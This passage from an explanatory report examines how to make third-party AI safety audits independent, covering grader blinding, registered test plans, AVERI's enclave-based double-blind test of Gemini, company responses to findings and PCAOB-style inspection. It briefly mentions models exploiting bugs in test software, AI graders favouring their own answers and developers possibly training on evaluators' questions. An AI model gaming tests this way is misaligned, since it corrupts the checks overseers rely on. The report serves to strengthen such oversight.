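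They also want tiered accreditation, with specialist endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited work, such as technical analysis, and learn on the job. Groves and colleagues similarly recommend separate certification tracks and government funding for retraining, but some of their interviewees doubted that a certificate would mean much. If experienced auditors saw no need for one, it might mark its holder as a beginner. Paid work under supervision may therefore be more useful than another exam.

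If auditors trained inside a developer, they would form the ties that the training was meant to avoid. They could instead practise on open-weight models at a university, an evaluator or a government institute. They would have to learn about a developer's internal monitoring later, during supervised audits.

Recruiting from outside a new industry has a precedent. The Korea Times reports that an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, when electricity was burning down buildings. It became Underwriters Laboratories, now a familiar name in product safety. An accident investigator who moves into AI could start by working beside an experienced evaluator for six months. The main drawback is that the evaluator would get less testing done in that time.

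Training won't enlarge the pool much if the new auditors soon leave to work for developers. Suppose a programme trains 20 people a year. If 30% of its auditors leave the field each year, their number will level off at about 67, compared with 200 if only 10% leave. Cutting the departure rate from 30% to 10% would therefore enlarge the pool as much as training three times as many people.

Auditors are more likely to stay if they can build a career without returning to a developer. A public body or an independent fund could offer posts of five years or more, with senior jobs to move into and pay that doesn't depend on any developer's goodwill. Such an employer would struggle to match developers' salaries, but could offer job security and the freedom to publish. Rotating auditors among the developers they audit would limit their familiarity with any one company's staff and keep their knowledge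 current, since they would see how several companies build and monitor their models.

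## Testing afterwards whether the audit was independent

Rotation, separate pay and a carefully mixed team make a biased audit less likely, but they can't show whether a particular audit was biased. An auditor can fill in every disclosure form honestly and still favour the developer. The report's verdict can't show this either. A favourable report may come from an impartial auditor who tested a safe model or a biased one who tested an unsafe model, and an auditor who writes a harsh report may own shares in a rival. Checking for bias requires comparing the auditor's decisions with something the auditor couldn't adjust to suit the result, such as a plan written before testing or the grades of a second team.

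### Plans, second teams and dissent

An auditor who decides how to score a test after seeing the answers can pick whichever defensible method gives the more welcome result. Medical researchers address this by registering their plans before they collect data. An AI evaluator's plan would list the tasks, the number of attempts, the hours of elicitation, the pass threshold and how to treat refusals and crashes. In the invented test with 40 hacking tasks, such a plan would have committed the evaluator to one of the eight combinations of choices before anyone knew the result.

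Publishing the plan early would show the developer the test. The evaluator could instead leave a sealed copy with a regulator or publish a hash, a short code calculated from the document. Changing a single word of the plan would change the code, so readers could later confirm that they had the original.

A registered plan can still be lenient, so a second expert should read it before testing starts. Evaluators also learn things during testing that can justify departing from the plan. For example, if the model exploits a bug in the test software, the evaluator should investigate even if the plan doesn't include this. The report should list each departure, with its date and reason, and also give the result under the original plan.

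A second team can check the grading by redoing a random sample, as the backchecks in Gujarat did. If 20 of 400 grades are wrong, a random sample of 40 will include at least one wrong grade about 88% of the time. The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Competent graders will differ over borderline answers, but if neither team is biased, each should be the more lenient one about half the time. If they disagree on ten answers, the first team would be more lenient on nine or more only about 1% of the time by chance. A third party should then read the ten answers, because the second team may be the biased one.

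Members of the first team may also disagree without readers learning about it. Each member could write down a verdict before the lead drafts the report, which would give the tally and the minority's reasons. The developer could remove security details from a dissent on the same terms as from the rest of the report, but could not remove the dissent itself. Dissenters should be free to leave their names off, although in a team of four their colleagues could easily guess who they were. Readers can infer little from the absence of dissent, but they can use a published dissent to decide which of the team's judgements to examine.

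### Hiding the developer's name from graders

Graders who don't know which developer made a model can't knowingly favour it. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* describes how Prolific uses blind tests with a representative sample of people to compare models. Those tests measure what users think of a model rather than how safe it is, but a safety evaluator could use the same method. The evaluator would collect answers from the audited model and three others, remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before giving them to the graders.

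Graders may still recognise a model's style, so the evaluator should ask them to guess which model wrote each answer. With four models, they would be right about 25% of the time by chance. If they are right 60% of the time, the blinding has failed. Blinding may also fail with AI graders. Ansari and colleagues found that the models they tested still favoured their own answers when the names were hidden. Blinding also doesn't address decisions made before grading, such as how hard to push the model.

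An evaluator can also test whether seeing the developer's name affects its graders. It gives them answers that a separate panel has already agreed are unsafe, with the developer's name attached to a randomly chosen half. It then compares how often the graders wrongly call the answers safe with and without the name.

Suppose the evaluator wants to be able to detect an error rate of 20% with the name and 10% without it. It must first choose how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of announcing a difference when the name has no effect. Having 80% power means that, if the true rates are 20% and 10%, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of answers needed in each group is roughly:

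n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 answers in each group.

All 400 answers have to be unsafe. If only one in 20 of the model's answers is unsafe, the evaluator would need about 8,000 answers to find enough, though it could use unsafe answers from older models instead. Detecting a smaller difference, such as between error rates of 15% and 10%, would take many more unsafe answers, nearly 700 in each group. The formula also treats every grade as a separate judgement, so the evaluator should spread the work over many graders, because two people who each grade 200 answers may both be unusually strict.

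Finding no statistically significant difference would not prove that the graders were unbiased. Suppose they wrongly pass 30 of the 200 named answers (15%) and 24 of the 200 unnamed ones (12%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, named minus unnamed, runs from about −4 to +10 percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with the name having no effect, but also with it having nearly the effect the evaluator was looking for. Even if the true rates were 20% and 10%, one experiment in five would miss the difference. If they were 15% and 10%, about two in three would. An honest report would give the interval and state that the experiment would probably have detected a 10-point effect but did not detect one.

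### AVERI's double-blind test of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes tests in which the evaluators could not see a Gemini model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. Google's use of "double-blind" differs from the term's meaning in drug trials, where neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug.

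Evaluators usually send their questions to a model through the developer's own servers. The developer could in principle read the questions and train its next model to answer them well. Giving evaluators the model's weights would prevent this, but the weights are among the developer's most valuable secrets. According to MINT Lab's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, the people who ran the pilot knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had received a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

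AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, mostly does research on auditing, but it ran the first of the two tests itself. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest Gemini 2.5 model. The questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the organisation MLCommons. Google's model weights and AVERI's questions went in encrypted form into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer in Google's cloud whose memory Google can't read. Software from the non-profit OpenMined would run there only after both Google and AVERI had approved the code. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, which it then graded. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran the second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

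The partners published the method and its weaknesses but no safety score for the model. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public therefore knows that Google would have found it hard to prepare for the questions, but not how the model answered them.

The pilot didn't address bias among the graders, because AVERI knew whose model it was grading. The pilot also made the grading harder to check. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, so it couldn't point out a grade that was too harsh, though a second evaluator with access to both could have. A future test could run several developers' models in enclaves and shuffle the answers before grading, which would make it double-blind in the medical sense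 too.

AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. OpenMined lists Google among its early funders, and Brundage used to work for OpenAI, a Google rival. These ties look minor, and they would not all bias the audit in the same direction. Readers can weigh them because AVERI and OpenMined made them public, but no score was published, so readers have no verdict to check for bias.

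The secrecy was also incomplete. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the check. The model fitted on a single chip, but the largest models would need many. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing, and most of the extra effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code, which would probably be quicker the second time.

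### What companies do with outside findings

Readers can also look at what happened after a report came out. If the developer changed its model and credited the evaluator, that is some evidence that the finding was real and that the evaluator was willing to raise it.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026, looked for such responses. The researchers collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings.

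| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

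A company counted as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or an access limit, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings influenced policy, but only one led to binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, so it doesn't estimate how many they ignored. If a company fixed a flaw and told only the evaluator, or put the fix in its next model without explaining why, the study would count no response. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could draw attackers to the flaw or help someone sue. Some of the findings may also have been wrong, and other researchers might disagree about which responses were "proportionate". The safest conclusion is that the public usually can't tell whether a company acted on a serious finding.

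The figure also can't show how independent the evaluators were, because a company can ignore an independent evaluator and respond promptly to a friendly one that raises only small problems. But the lack of public responses deprives readers of a useful check. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up would help. An audit contract could include a simple version that gives the developer 60 days to answer each serious finding in writing, with a fix, a date for one or a reason for not making one. The next report would list any findings still unresolved, and a new auditor would inherit the list.

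### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB also inspects a sample of financial auditors' completed audits. According to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, it inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 public companies and at least once every three years if they audit fewer, with a few exceptions. Inspectors read the auditors' working papers and interview the team. They discuss any suspected problem with the firm and, if they still have concerns, send a written comment that the firm can answer. In the most serious deficiencies, the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though this doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

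PCAOB inspectors choose most of the audits they review for apparent risk and the rest at random. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* states that firms can't influence the choice. Among firms inspected every year, random picks made up 15% of the total in 2018 and 22% in 2019, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). Because most of the sample is chosen for risk, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies is probably higher than it would be if inspectors reviewed every audit. That share could also change when inspectors choose differently, even if the auditors' work stays the same.

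In 2025 the board examined parts of 780 audits and inspected 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the shares with serious deficiencies:

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
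| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

The accounting profession sees this as evidence that inspection works. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) describes the lower rates as a sign that firms are making meaningful progress on problems found in earlier inspections. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, also credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

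*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that the Big Four's results may have improved because of changes at the PCAOB, which inspects them, rather than better audits. It puts the odds that chance produced the improvement at 1 in 14,000. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The PCAOB dated the Big Four's previous inspection reports on the same day, but dated the latest ones over about nine weeks. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

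A falling deficiency rate is therefore as ambiguous as a favourable audit report, since better auditors and more lenient inspectors would both produce one. International figures add to the doubt. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) covers a yearly survey of audit regulators, who inspect firms in the six largest global networks. The share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 26% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, whereas the Big Four's US rate fell from 26% in 2022 to 8%. Regulators choose audits and define findings differently, so the gap does not prove leniency in the US.

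These rates are weak evidence that inspection improves audits, because they include no similar firms that weren't inspected. A better check would use something the inspectors don't control, such as how often companies later have to correct their accounts. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that the board was still working to identify what had produced the results. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that he had already outlined plans in June to revamp the inspections. Those changes may make future rates harder to compare with these.

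The case for inspecting AI auditors therefore rests more on incentives than on these figures. An auditor who knows that an outsider may read the working papers has a reason to keep good ones and to justify each choice. Only six companies are under the White House Accord, so an inspectorate could review every audit each year instead of a sample. It should publish its findings for each audit, because a single bad one would raise the failure rate from 0 to 17%. If the number of audits grows, it should choose some at random and report their results separately.

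PCAOB inspectors see only the records the auditor kept and what the company has made public. They can't question the company's managers. An AI auditor would therefore have to save every test transcript and reserve the right, in its contract with the developer, to show confidential material to an inspector. Inspectors should also check independence directly. The PCAOB's reports include a part on apparent breaches of the independence rules, including those that firms discovered themselves. The inspectors need checking too, because many would come from the organisations they inspect. The Columbia post calls on Congress to ask whether former Big Four staff at the PCAOB and the SEC stayed out of their old firms' reports.

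### Five questions for readers of an audit report

Most readers can't repeat a test or inspect an auditor, but they can look at what the report discloses. Staufer and colleagues recommend that a report describe the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access, the integrity of the process and any outside review. Someone who mainly wants to judge the auditor's independence can start with five questions:

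- Who chose the audit team? An outside body or an independent board committee is a better answer than the managers whose work the team checked. METR's list of evaluations in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* at least shows whether the developer took part. It marks the September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 "Partnership" and the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement".
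- Which ties did the team disclose? A statement that nobody had a conflict means little unless the report also lists what the members had to answer, including questions about past jobs, job talks and close relationships.
- Who withdrew, and from which part of the work? In a field this small, a report with no withdrawals may mean that nobody looked very hard for ties.
- What could the developer edit? The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, while the company wrote its own summary of their main findings. Readers of such a summary should look for the evaluators' own version.
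- What did the team leave untested? The scope that OpenAI agreed with METR's investigators after the Hugging Face incident excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training, as MINT Lab reports. Readers who know about that gap won't mistake the report for a review of OpenAI's training.

Anyone about to rely on the report for an important decision should ask the auditor for any missing answer, which the auditor should be able to supply in a day or two. A missing answer is not evidence of bias.
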